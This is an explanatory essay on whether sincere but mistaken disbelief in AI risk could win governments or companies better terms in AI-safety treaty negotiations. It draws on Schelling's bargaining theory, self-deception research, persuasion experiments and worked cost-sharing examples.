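# Self-deception as a bargaining posture in AI negotiations

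## What is being bargained over, and how could a belief affect the price?

Self-deception can work as a bargaining posture because a negotiator who sincerely holds a convenient belief may get better terms than one who only professes it. In negotiations about artificial intelligence, the convenient belief is that advanced AI carries little risk of catastrophe. A government or company that believes this has less reason to pay for precautions, so the other side may have to bear more of the cost to get a deal. The idea draws on evolutionary psychology and bargaining theory. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) proposed in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a negotiator can gain by visibly giving up the freedom to concede. Informed people disagree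 about how large the risk from AI is, and a negotiator who rates it low may be right.

### What the parties negotiate

The simplest restraint on AI is a ceiling on the computation, or "compute", used to train a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sets out a "Compute Pause Button", a set of rules and technical controls that would stop any training run above a critical threshold. Models could still become more capable under a ceiling, because developers also improve them through better data and algorithms. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore pairs its limits on large-scale training with restrictions on research. Inspectors would check that the medium-scale training it still allows uses only approved methods, and enforcement would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions.

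The parties also negotiate over who inspects and what inspectors may look at. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives as one possibility a technical body with staff from some of the signatory countries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers three jobs for such inspectors: finding where the computers are, confirming that known computers are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that the results of model tests are authentic. It assumes "substantial political will" for cooperation, which is a lot to assume when one party thinks there is little to prevent.

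Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, analyses a fuller proposal, "Plan A" from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The United States and China would pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters. Safety research would continue, and Gan finds that the agreement lasts longer if the two countries verifiably match each other's efforts on it. So an AI agreement involves paying for inspectors and safety research and giving up progress. Inspection may also expose secrets, a risk that Gan leaves out of his model.

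States are the parties to these treaties, but others bargain too. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the American and Chinese governments are discussing test methods and an alert channel for serious incidents. Six technology companies have agreed with the White House on dates for hiring outside auditors, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026). Regulators would also bargain under a federal law that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in November 2026. The law would let a regulator forbid the release of a model that proved too dangerous, according to *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026).

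### Reservation points, impasse and free-riding

A party's reservation point is the worst terms it would accept rather than have no agreement. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, so that is the buyer's reservation point, whatever the buyer says. If the owner would sell for anything above $15,000, every price between the two figures leaves both better off than no sale. These prices make up the bargaining range. An impasse is a failure to agree even though a bargaining range exists. If the owner wanted at least $25,000, there would be no range, and no sale would be the sensible outcome.

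Self-interest alone does not fix the price within the range. At any price there, at least one party would have been willing to concede more, and the other knows it. Schelling's explanation of why anyone finally concedes is "Because he thinks the other will not." The outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do, so anything that changes those expectations, including what a party seems to believe, can change the price.

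Free-riding means benefiting from something without helping to provide it. AI developers can free-ride on safety because one developer's precautions lower the danger for everyone. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported in September that the heads of rival AI companies were calling for a slowdown, with competition and profit among the obstacles. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, who still benefit from any safety its restraint provides.

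Caring less about the outcome can be an advantage here. Schelling imagined two projects, each with a cost of 3, worth 2 to one party and 4 to the other. Each project needs one party to carry it out alone, and the parties cannot compensate each other. As long as they discuss the projects separately, the keener party pays for both. Threatening to drop one would not make the other party take it on, since that party would be paying 3 for something worth 2 to it. The less interested party pays nothing and gets a total benefit of 4.

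### An invented example

Two sides, A and B, can sign an AI safety agreement that costs 120 in total. It cuts the chance of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and each side puts its loss from that catastrophe at 1,000. Each side therefore gains 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 from the agreement, before paying for it. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

Neither side would buy the agreement alone, since it would pay 120 for a benefit of 100. Together they gain 200 for 120, which leaves a surplus of 80 to divide. Each side would pay at most 100, its reservation point, so A's share of the cost can be anywhere from 20 to 100, with B paying the rest. Schelling describes the same problem with two neighbours and a drainage ditch that costs $1,000 and is worth $800 to each of them.

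| A pays | B pays | A's net gain | B's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| No agreement | No agreement | 0 | 0 |

If both sides see the facts correctly and split the surplus evenly, each pays 60 and gains 40. Without an agreement, each gets 0. This limits free-riding, because if one side offered less than 20, the other would have to pay more than 100 and the deal would fall through.

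The even split is an assumption that the arithmetic does not imply. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) gives one reason to expect it. When a game has several equilibria, anything in its setting or history that draws the players' attention to one of them can lead each player to expect it and then to act on it. Equal shares are an obvious candidate when two sides have equal stakes, but less so once one side says it has less at stake.

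The example also treats the cost as a sum of money that the sides can divide as they like. Schelling warned that economic examples involve divisible things more often than life does. He described a scoutmaster's job that takes 10 hours a week and is worth 8 hours to each of two neighbours. One man has to do all of it, and the two may never agree on what he should get in return. The cost of an AI pause is only partly divisible, because one government can pay for the other's inspectors but cannot pause on the other's behalf.

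Each side's 100 is a loss multiplied by a probability, and the probability is a judgement. Gan runs his model with a 75% chance of catastrophe for unrestrained development and again with 25%, and says that his figures describe a scenario. In the model, two countries can sustain a pause as long as the monitoring that deters cheating costs no more than either of them gains from cooperating. In his main example, this condition holds for 18.9 months, but it never holds if monitoring costs twice as much. Part of the gain is a lower risk of catastrophe. A government that sees little risk to remove will estimate a smaller gain and tolerate less monitoring cost, whether or not it has judged the risk correctly. A party's beliefs can therefore affect the price, because its reservation point depends on what it thinks the agreement is worth.

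### Four negotiators

Suppose side A can choose among four kinds of negotiator. An accurate negotiator knows that, in the example, the agreement lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. A bluffer knows this too but claims that the agreement hardly lowers it at all. An honest doubter has weighed the evidence fairly and concluded that the reduction is small. The example assumes this conclusion is wrong, but in real talks the honest doubter may be right. A self-deceiver also believes the reduction is small, but because they want it to be true. Both the honest doubter and the self-deceiver sincerely doubt the risk, and the other side may find it very hard to tell them apart.

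Self-deception is holding a belief against the evidence one has, because one wants it or finds it useful, without consciously lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) notes that philosophers would dispute almost any definition. An older model treats self-deception as lying to oneself, which would require a person to believe and disbelieve the same thing at once, and to fall for a trick while knowing it is one. Some philosophers keep the intention to deceive and explain the puzzle by supposing that the mind is divided or that the process is spread over time. In one of their cases, an official forges records to hide a crime, forgets having done so, and a year later believes the records.

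Other accounts do not require intention. On Alfred Mele's account, a person deceives herself if, among other conditions, a motive biases how she handles the evidence and so leads her to a false belief, while the evidence she has favours the opposite view. A mother who misreads signs of her daughter's learning difficulties because she badly wants her to have none would be deceiving herself, even if she never meant to. The short definition above is close to Mele's but does not require the belief to be false, because nobody can yet check most beliefs about AI catastrophe against the outcome.

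Philosophers also disagree about whether a group can deceive itself, which matters when the parties are states and companies. It is safer to apply the term "self-deception" to the ministers, executives and envoys who negotiate for them.

A low estimate of AI risk is not in itself evidence of self-deception. To prove self-deception, an accuser would have to show that the negotiator's own evidence pointed to a higher risk, and that a motive distorted how the negotiator read it. Showing that the negotiator had a motive is not enough. A minister whose country sells chips gains from thinking the risk is low, and the head of a leading AI company may gain from strict rules that smaller rivals cannot afford, but either may still have reasoned well.

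### Two routes from belief to better terms

On the persuasion route, sincere disbelief in the danger helps because the worried counterpart comes to share it. Von Hippel and Trivers argue that conscious liars risk giving themselves away and spend mental effort on the lie, while people who believe their own story avoid both problems and may face milder retribution if the falsehood comes out. On this theory, an AI negotiator who truly thinks the danger is slight could make the case more convincingly than a bluffer, and a counterpart whose alarm faded would ask for a shorter pause or fewer inspections. That suits a party that wants to be left alone. It does less for a party that wants an agreement at the other side's expense, because a counterpart who no longer worries has little reason to make concessions.

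On the commitment route, the counterpart stays as worried as before but sees that the disbeliever would walk away. A commitment, in Schelling's sense, is a visible loss of one's own freedom to give way, which leaves the last choice to the other side. His house buyer makes a binding $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him more than $21,000 in total for a house worth $20,000 to him, so a seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or keep the house. Sincere disbelief might have the same effect without a bet. A negotiator who thinks an AI agreement is worth little would refuse to give up much for it, and a worried counterpart who understood this would have to give up more or go without an agreement.

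Schelling wrote that a person making a threat may pretend to underrate his own losses, so that others expect him to carry it out by mistake. For people trying to ward off a threat, he wrote, "Best of all may be genuine ignorance, obstinacy, or simple disbelief", because it may convince the other side more than pretending would. He added that if it does not, and the other side commits itself to the threat anyway, both lose.

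## Does deceiving oneself make one more convincing?

The persuasion route depends on the claim that a negotiator who really believes AI is safe will convince a worried counterpart more easily than a bluffer would. Over the past decade, experimenters have tested parts of this claim and found that people who expect to have to persuade others become a little more confident in private, and that listeners rate confident speakers somewhat higher. The effects are small, and the participants were mostly students, online workers and competitive debaters, not diplomats.

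### Why a liar might do better to believe the lie

Trivers sketched the idea in his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. If animals gain by deceiving one another, natural selection should favour animals that can detect deceit. That should in turn favour deceivers who do not know they are deceiving, because they cannot give away what they do not know. The psychologist Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, wrote that Trivers's sentence "might have the highest ratio of profundity to words" in the history of the social sciences. He then criticised how other psychologists had used it.

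The fuller theory that Trivers published with von Hippel in 2011 starts from the difficulties of lying. An envoy who privately fears a catastrophe but assures the other delegation that there is nothing to worry about may look or sound nervous. She also has to keep track of both what she believes and what she is claiming, and avoid revealing what she believes. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, point out that this mental effort could also become visible, for instance if she takes longer to come up with arguments. If she had come to believe that the danger was slight, she would have only one account to remember and nothing to hide.

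People also tend to punish an honest mistake less than a lie. If the danger later proved large, the other side might forgive an envoy who had believed her own reassurances, or at least agree to meet her again. For governments that must negotiate with each other for years, this could matter more than whether an envoy's face shows that she is lying.

Von Hippel and Trivers add that self-deception can help people even when they have no particular lie to tell, because those who overrate themselves show more confidence than the facts warrant, and others often reward confidence. Soldà and colleagues cite a study of 894 high-school boys over two school years, in which those who overrated their sporting ability became more popular. On this view, a delegation that was wrongly sure of its technical judgement might have more influence in a meeting than a better-informed delegation that kept mentioning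 its doubts.

The claim about visible signs is the weakest part of the argument. Liars may well feel more nervous than truth-tellers, but researchers have found that they do not generally show more of the nervous behaviour that laypeople and professionals look for. In the laboratory, people spot lies only slightly more often than they would by guessing. If listeners rarely catch a bluffer, she gains little by believing her own story.

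Defenders of the theory reply that laboratories make lying too easy. Elsewhere, people try to deceive spouses, recruiters and loan officers, who may know them better or have more at stake. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) propose that people often detect lies unconsciously, and become aware of them when being deceived would do them more harm than showing distrust. In talks about dangerous technology, believing a false reassurance could be disastrous, but calling the other side's envoy a liar could end the talks. The proposal therefore gives no clear prediction about how well diplomats would detect a bluff.

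The theory also has to explain how people come to believe convenient falsehoods. Von Hippel and Trivers describe several ways, most of them ordinary habits of thought that have become biased. People can look for information where they expect to find welcome answers, or stop looking once they find one. An official who wanted to hear that AI was safe might commission a second opinion after an alarming report but not after a reassuring one.

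A person can also interpret evidence unevenly, looking hard for flaws in unwelcome findings and accepting the others. Memory can also distort evidence. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) cites research on managers who misremembered feedback about their past performance in ways that kept their confidence high. People can do all of this without deciding to deceive themselves.

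### What the critics dispute

Von Hippel and Trivers argue that one person can be both deceiver and deceived because mental processes can be partly separate. A person's conscious memories and attitudes can differ from their unconscious ones, and their automatic behavior can conflict with their deliberate behavior. The truth could then be stored in the mind but unavailable to the part that produces speech.

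Pinker accepts this explanation but wants psychologists to take it literally. He reserves the term "self-deception" for a mind that holds both an accurate and a distorted representation of the same fact, and in which the part with the accurate one controls what the other part learns. A single wrong belief does not qualify. If a thermostat reads too high and its owner sets it higher to compensate, he says, there is no need to call this self-deception. Many supposed cases, such as people overrating their own looks, may involve a biased estimate and no accurate one.

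Unlike Pinker's standard, the definition of self-deception used here does not require a person to hold a hidden accurate belief alongside the false one. The experiments described below measure the beliefs that people report in private, usually when they are rewarded for accuracy. They can show that the prospect of persuading someone shifts those beliefs, but they do not test for a hidden accurate belief. By Pinker's standard, they are evidence of bias but not yet of self-deception.

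Pinker's other objection concerns beliefs that are supposed to benefit only the person who holds them. Psychologists often say that people are overoptimistic because optimism motivates them. Pinker replies that a mind could get the same motivation by changing its rule for when to act, while keeping its information accurate. Suppose a venture is worth trying and has a 35% chance of success. Someone who acts only when the chance exceeds 50% has to overestimate it, say at 70%, before she will go ahead. Someone who acts whenever it exceeds 30% can go ahead without overestimating it, and she keeps an accurate estimate that she may need for something else.

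Pinker illustrates the harm of distorting one's own information with a thermometer. Someone who always dresses too warmly could alter the thermometer to show 35°F when the temperature is really 30°F. He would then wear lighter clothes, but he would also leave his potted plants outside to freeze. A government likewise uses its estimate of AI risk for many decisions. If it wants better terms, it could keep the estimate accurate and refuse more offers. If it lowers the estimate instead, it may also spend too little on safety at home. Pinker allows one good reason to distort the information itself, which is that an audience is trying to detect deception. That exception covers self-deception used to persuade others, so his criticism narrows the theory without refuting it.

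Other psychologists and economists give more weight to private benefits than he does. Soldà and colleagues describe the common view that people enjoy believing they are better than they are, along with economic models in which an inflated belief helps people to persevere. Another idea, self-signalling, is that people act partly to give themselves evidence about what kind of person they are. A minister might play down the danger from AI because it frightens her, or because she wants to see herself as someone who does not panic. She would be as sincere as a minister whose belief grew out of a need to persuade. But a comforting belief should be there whether or not anyone is listening, while a belief that serves persuasion should grow stronger when there is someone to persuade.

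The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier is more sceptical. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* reports his view that overconfidence may backfire in the long run and that the term "self-deception" is misleading, since no part of a person deliberately fools another part. Von Hippel and Trivers disagree with him on both points. Von Hippel even advises anyone whose success depends on persuading others to start by persuading themselves.

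A person who no longer knows the truth cannot use it, but one commentary published with the 2011 article suggested that self-deception might be temporary, with deceivers unable to recall the facts during the deception but able to recall them later. It also predicted that people would deceive themselves more when facing a higher-status listener or a larger audience, because the risk of detection would be greater. It described early results in which low-status people kept information from themselves when they had a motive to deceive someone of higher status, but not when the listener was an equal. If this holds more widely, an official from a weaker country might be more prone to self-deception in front of a powerful delegation than among her peers.

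### An intelligence test and a job interview

In 2019, the economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele published the experiment that Soldà and colleagues describe as the closest to their own. Schwardmann and van der Weele recruited 288 people in Munich, with an average age of 23. Each took a ten-minute intelligence test and belonged to an anonymous group of four. The experimenters then told half of them, the "contestants", that they could later earn €15 by convincing other participants, in short face-to-face meetings, that they had done well on the test. The other half, the control group, did not yet know about the meetings.

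Next, everyone privately estimated the chance that they were among the top two in their group of four. The experimenters promised to keep the answers confidential and paid for accuracy. Each person stated what chance of winning €3 in a lottery seemed as good to them as a bet that paid €3 if they were in the top two. Exaggerating or understating their confidence could not help them and might leave them with the worse bet, so they had a reason to report what they actually believed, even if they planned to boast in the meetings.

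| Average stated chance of being in the top two | Expecting to persuade | Control group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment (288 people) | 62.0% | 57.8% | 4.2 |
| Follow-up (400 people) | 60.8% | 54.4% | 6.4 |

Half of the participants could be in the top two, so well-calibrated participants would have put their chances at 50% on average. In the main experiment, the control group, which had nobody to persuade, was overconfident by 7.8 percentage points and the contestants by 12.0, so most of the contestants' overconfidence had a cause other than the wish to persuade. In the follow-up, the control group was overconfident by only 4.4 points and the participants who expected to persuade someone by 10.8, so the wish to persuade explained a larger share.

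The gap in the main experiment was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in twenty). It is no longer significant at the usual level without the answer of one member of the control group, who put their chance at 5%. Schwardmann and van der Weele argue that this answer may belong in the data, because the person was not in the top two and was therefore being realistic, and their theory predicts that such realism should be rarer among people with a reason to persuade others. That is a fair point, but the result still needed to be replicated. The follow-up found a larger gap with stronger statistical support (p = 0.006). In the two samples combined, the gap was about 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 9.

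In the follow-up, the researchers also tested why contestants were overconfident. They paid people to predict whether more confident contestants had received better ratings, and found suggestive evidence that the overconfidence came from a wish to be persuasive. They found no evidence for three other motives: easing guilt about lying, enjoying the prospect of good news, and wanting to look consistent to the experimenter.

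The second half of the main experiment tested whether confidence makes people more convincing. Confident and unconfident people also differ in other ways, such as charm or ability, so the experimenters changed people's confidence at random. Each contestant saw a ball drawn from an urn. For people in the top two, the urn held 15 black balls and 5 red ones, and for everyone else it held 5 black and 15 red. A black ball therefore suggested that a contestant was in the top two, but one person in four got a ball of the misleading colour.

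Someone who thought they had a 60% chance of being in the top two should raise that to about 82% if the ball drawn was black and lower it to about 33% if it was red. Two people with the same ability could therefore enter the interviews with very different levels of confidence because of luck in the draw.

The former control group now acted as employers. Each employer met four contestants in turn, behind a partition. Each contestant said one sentence, giving the percentage chance that they were in the top two, and the employer had a few seconds to study their face and posture. Employers could win €10 for accurate judgements, and a contestant earned €15 if a randomly chosen employer rated them among the top two.

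Contestants who drew a black ball received ratings 5.65 points higher on the 100-point scale than equally able contestants who drew a red one. After allowing for how far the balls moved people's beliefs, the experimenters estimated that each extra point of private confidence raised the rating by 0.32 points. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.57, and is based on 384 ratings, four for each of 96 contestants.

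Combining the two halves of the experiment gives a rough estimate of how much the prospect of persuading someone improves the outcome. If that prospect adds 4.2 points of confidence, and each point raises the contestant's rating by 0.32, the rating rises by about 1.3 points out of 100. With the follow-up's 6.4 points, it rises by about 2. That might decide a close contest, but most people would not notice it.

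The multiplication also assumes that confidence from self-deception impresses employers as much as confidence from evidence. It may, since the speaker feels equally sure in both cases, but nobody showed this. The experiment tested the two links of the theory with different kinds of confidence, and the confidence that impressed employers came from the coloured balls, which were real but unreliable evidence.

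Contestants also chose what number to say, which complicates the comparison with bluffing. When the experimenters accounted for the spoken number, each extra point in it went with a rating 0.28 points higher, and each extra point of private belief added another 0.29. They conclude that words and unspoken signals mattered about equally. A bluffer can say any number, so she could hope to get the first gain without believing it. Only the second gain is a reason to be sincere, and it would disappear on a conference call or in an exchange of written drafts.

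In a third of the sessions, employers took a three-minute tutorial on spotting lies before the interviews. If sincerity helps because it hides the signs of lying, it should help more when listeners know what to look for. In these sessions, employers seemed to ignore confidence and pick out the people who had done well. But by chance, very few contestants in this group had drawn a misleading ball, so confidence and ability were almost impossible to separate. Schwardmann and van der Weele published the results for the sake of disclosure and said that they were hard to interpret. The experiment therefore could not show whether self-deception helps to convince listeners trained to spot lies, which is the question that matters most when the listeners are suspicious, well-trained diplomats.

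### Essays and debates

The Munich contestants were trying to convince others of their own abilities, whereas an envoy who says that AI is safe is making a claim about the world. In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) studied a situation closer to the envoy's. They asked people to persuade others about something other than their own abilities, and measured both how one-sidedly they handled information and how persuasive they were. They concluded that self-deception helps people persuade others. As in the theory, the bias enters when people gather information, before they start to argue.

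Soldà and colleagues examined this step more closely, first with online workers and then in a laboratory. Participants took a 30-question general-knowledge test. Half then estimated their own scores, with bonuses of $1 or $2 for the most accurate, and afterwards wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well. The other half did these two tasks in reverse order. In both groups, participants learned of the second task only after finishing the first. Putting the essay first tests whether writers came to believe their own boasts, because those who were only bluffing could still estimate honestly to earn a bonus.

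The people who wrote first gave higher estimates of their performance, although the two halves had scored about the same. The experimenters also varied the feedback people received. Some got none, some saw their results on ten questions that matched the difficulty of the whole test, and some chose which ten answers to check. The people preparing to persuade tended to choose answers that brought them good news. People who felt more confident were more successful in convincing reviewers.

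Five reviewers read each essay without meeting its writer, so the confident writers cannot have won them over by looking or sounding relaxed. Their essays must have been better, perhaps because they made bolder claims or gave more plausible reasons. This supports the idea that conviction helps people persuade, but not the mechanism Trivers first proposed, in which self-deception hides the signs of a lie. This result is more relevant to diplomacy because much of a negotiation takes place in writing.

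Competitive debating offers a harder test, because debaters are skilled persuaders who are used to arguing whichever side they are given. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments between 2019 and 2021. The organisers randomly assign debaters to propose or oppose a motion, such as one regretting the EU's introduction of freedom of movement. Debaters have 15 minutes to prepare and may not research the topic. Because the assignment is random, any systematic difference between the two sides' beliefs must come from it.

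Just before each debate, the researchers asked debaters how likely a relevant factual statement was to be true, and paid them for accuracy. They also asked how likely the proposing side was to win most of the other debates on the same motion, which measures debaters' confidence in the case separately from their confidence in themselves. Finally, they asked debaters to divide money between a neutral charity and one that favoured a side of the motion.

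After fifteen minutes of preparation, debaters on opposing sides already disagreed about the facts. They were more likely to believe a statement if it helped their case, and they thought their side had the stronger arguments. Both effects were about a quarter of a standard deviation. The way they divided money between charities showed only weak signs of the same bias. The effects were about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that those studies may have used unusually divisive topics, or that journals may have favoured striking results.

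After an hour of argument, debaters could list more points in favour of the other side than before, but the two sides' beliefs remained about as far apart. Paying for accuracy did not remove the gap either. At two of the tournaments, the researchers offered some debaters a prize of €50 and others €5. The larger prize made no difference to beliefs about facts. It seemed to reduce debaters' confidence in their own side, but by too little to rule out chance. The published version, *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022), stresses the same two findings.

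Judges also gave higher scores to debaters whose own views matched the side they had drawn, which suggests that belief helps. But sincerity may not be the reason, since people usually know more arguments for what they already think.

### Does this count as self-deception?

People who have to argue for a position could come to believe it without deceiving themselves, simply because they spent more time on that side of the question. A debater who prepares six arguments for a motion and two against will find the motion more convincing, and her only mistake is forgetting that she chose which arguments to look for. Schwardmann and colleagues found that uneven preparation explains part of the effect in their study.

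*Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception* (Zhang and Rand, 2025) compares people who try to persuade others with people who only summarise arguments. The summarisers read and think about the same kind of material but have nobody to win over. If their beliefs shift as much as the persuaders' do, exposure to the arguments is enough to explain the change. Only an extra shift among the persuaders would suggest that wanting to persuade had affected their beliefs.

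The criticism applies most strongly to the debates, where debaters answered the survey after spending 15 minutes building one case. It also applies to the essays, because people estimated their own performance after writing in praise of it. Their choice of which answers to check suggests a motive more strongly, but they may just have needed favourable material for a persuasive essay. The Munich experiment is harder to explain this way, because the contestants reported their beliefs soon after learning about the interviews, with no essay to write and no arguments to read. They may have used the time to think of reasons why they had done well, but the gap between them and the control group appeared before they had argued anything to anyone.

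An envoy who has spent six months preparing the case that AI risk is low will probably believe it more than she did at the start, whether because she needs to believe it or because she has read only one side. Her sincerity would be real in both cases, so the cause matters less to her counterpart in the talks than to anyone who wants to correct her view. If she has read only one side, she might change her mind after reading the other, although an hour of hearing the other side was not enough for the debaters. If she needs the belief, she would have a reason to resist.

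These results also suggest that bluffing can turn into self-deception. A government might instruct an official to play down a danger that she privately takes seriously. If she resembles the debaters, she will start to believe what she was told to say, and her team's bluff may become something closer to sincere disbelief without anyone having planned it. An envoy on the other side whose job is to stress the danger may likewise come to overrate it. When both sides drift in this way, they disagree more and have a harder time reaching a deal.

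### From the interview room to a delegation

Nobody in these experiments had to persuade an opponent. The Munich employers earned money for judging correctly and did not care which contestants were good. Reviewers read essays by strangers, and debating judges are meant to be impartial. The counterpart in AI talks already has a position, and accepting that the danger is small might mean giving up a policy it has defended at home. The closest comparison is the opposing team in a debate, and the opposing teams' views did not move closer together. The teams were trying to impress the judges, so this is weak evidence about whether they could have persuaded each other. But it is the only evidence here about committed opponents, and it does not support the idea that self-deception helps by persuading the other side.

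Confidence may also be less informative in diplomacy than it was in the Munich study. Employers there had not seen the contestants' test results, and contestants who had done better were more confident on average, so their confidence gave employers real information. On AI risk, both delegations can read the same published research and employ their own specialists, so the other side can learn little from one envoy's certainty that it could not find out for itself. Confidence could count for more when only one side has the relevant knowledge. If a company's representative says that tests on an unreleased model turned up nothing alarming, her listeners, like the employers, have not seen the results and may have to rely more on her manner.

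A long negotiation could make sincere disbelief more or less useful. A contestant had to be convincing for only one sentence, while an envoy may meet the same people for months. A bluffer then has many more chances to contradict herself, and the strain of remembering two accounts should grow, so sincerity might help more than it did in the laboratory. But the other side also has months to check what she says, and her manner should matter less once its experts have studied the evidence. The experiments cannot show which effect is larger, because none of them gave listeners time to investigate.

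More experienced and more successful debaters had less distorted beliefs about facts, but they overrated the strength of their own side as much as novices did. Experts on a delegation may similarly get technical details right, such as how much computing power a training run used, and still be too sure of their overall case. Debate training does not make people immune to this overconfidence. Schwardmann and colleagues mention that politicians such as Margaret Thatcher, Jimmy Carter and Boris Johnson belonged to debating societies.

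Experienced listeners can also allow for the bias. When the researchers asked expert debating judges to predict the study's results, the judges expected debaters to come to believe in the sides they had drawn. Diplomats have probably watched colleagues come to believe in their instructions. A counterpart who expects this will treat an envoy's conviction as a sign of what her job requires and give it less weight as evidence about AI.

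Finally, a government can give separate people the roles that the theory places in one mind. Pinker's condition for self-deception was that an accurate representation should control what information reaches the distorted one. A government's intelligence service could hold a worrying assessment of AI risk while its envoy, who has never seen it, reassures the other side in good faith. She would have no signs of lying to hide. But she would not be deceiving herself, because her own evidence would support what she says, and her government would be deceiving both her and the counterpart. A government could also pick an envoy who already thinks the risk is low. This is a form of strategic delegation, in which a party chooses a negotiator whose beliefs or aims differ from its own in order to get better terms.

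Such an arrangement would keep the accurate estimate available for decisions at home, which an individual self-deceiver cannot easily do. It would also create a document that the other side's intelligence service could find. The government would have to remember not to rely on its envoy's reports about the seriousness of the danger, since it chose her because she did not believe in the danger.

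## How can a mistaken belief win better terms?

The debaters' views moved no closer to their opponents' after an hour of argument. That would not matter if a mistaken belief works through commitment. A negotiator who thinks AI is safe can leave her counterpart as worried as ever, as long as the counterpart expects her to refuse any deal whose terms don't suit her. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he kept seeing commitment used in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

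### Why a belief can work like a bet

Any buyer can claim that a house is worth only $16,000 to him, so he needs a way to prove it. Schelling notes that a true claim is easier to prove than a false one, and concludes that the buyer should make his claim true. If he likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business, and the house would be worth less to him. But he would lose in convenience what he saved in price. He does better to bet $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000, because the bet lowers what he is willing to pay and leaves the house as useful as before.

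A mistaken belief about AI can also win better terms. Suppose a government thinks an agreement would cut the chance of catastrophe by 4 percentage points, when the true figure is 10. It will refuse to concede more than a 4-point reduction is worth to it, but if it signs, it gets the full 10-point reduction.

A belief is harder to undo than a bet. Schelling points out that the seller could find the person who took the buyer's bet and offer him a modest sum to cancel it. No third party can cancel a belief, so the counterpart has to change the negotiator's mind. But a bet gives the negotiator more control. The buyer knows what the house is worth to him and can set his limit wherever he likes. People who have deceived themselves do not know the true value of the agreement, so they cannot choose how far their doubt should go.

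Schelling also describes a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. The man is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. Carrying out the threat would hurt him far more than the householder, so a man who seemed calm and sensible would be hard to believe. The bloodshot eyes suggest he may not have thought it through. A negotiator who walks away from a good AI agreement also harms her own side, and a counterpart who thinks she understands this will expect her to stay. If she sincerely doubts the danger, she sees no harm in leaving.

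The same difficulty affects every threat to do something that would hurt both sides. Once the threat has failed, the person who made it has no reason to carry it out, and the other side knows this. To make the threat credible, he can lie about the facts and claim that he would suffer little, or he can pretend to be mistaken about them. Schelling finds the second trick more interesting. A lie about the facts works only on someone who doesn't know them, but pretended error also works on someone who does. That matters in AI talks, where the counterpart may think it knows exactly how dangerous AI is. A negotiator who sincerely disbelieves in the danger can make the same threat without pretending.

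Schelling writes that genuine disbelief may be "best of all" for someone facing a threat. A worried government might threaten to abandon its own precautions unless another government accepts limits. If the second government sees no danger in that, the threat is useless, and the first may never make it. But the second government has to show its disbelief before the first commits itself. After that, Schelling writes, "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town".

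### What the belief is worth in money

The invented agreement from the first section shows how much a mistaken belief could be worth. It costs 120 and truly benefits each side by 100. Let *a* be the benefit that the disbeliever sees, *b* the benefit that the counterpart sees, and *C* the cost. Neither side will pay more than the benefit it sees, so *a* and *b* are their reservation points. The surplus, as the two sides see it, is *a* + *b* − *C*. If they split it evenly, the disbeliever pays what the agreement seems worth to her, less half of this surplus:

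*a* − (*a* + *b* − *C*)/2 = *C*/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2

The counterpart pays the rest. The two sides reach a deal only if *a* + *b* is at least *C*, because otherwise they would not together be willing to cover the cost.

Suppose the disbeliever thinks the agreement cuts the chance of catastrophe by 4 percentage points. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, she values the agreement at *a* = 40. The counterpart correctly estimates 10 points, so *b* = 100. The disbeliever then pays 60 − 30 = 30, and the counterpart pays 90. Since the agreement is worth 100 to each of them, the disbeliever gains 70 and the counterpart gains 10. Each would have gained 40 if both had estimated correctly.

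| Cut in risk that the disbeliever sees | She pays | Counterpart pays | Her true gain | Counterpart's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 points | 40 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 4 points | 30 | 90 | 70 | 10 |
| 2 points | 20 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| 1 point | No deal | No deal | 0 | 0 |

Disbelief works here by narrowing the bargaining range. With accurate beliefs, the disbeliever's share of the cost could be anywhere from 20 to 100. If she sees only 4 points of risk reduction, she will pay at most 40, so the range runs from 20 to 40 and its midpoint falls from 60 to 30. Each point she fails to see saves her 5, until she sees only 2. She then pays 20 and gains 80, the most she can get, and the counterpart is barely willing to sign. If she sees any less, there is no deal and she gains nothing.

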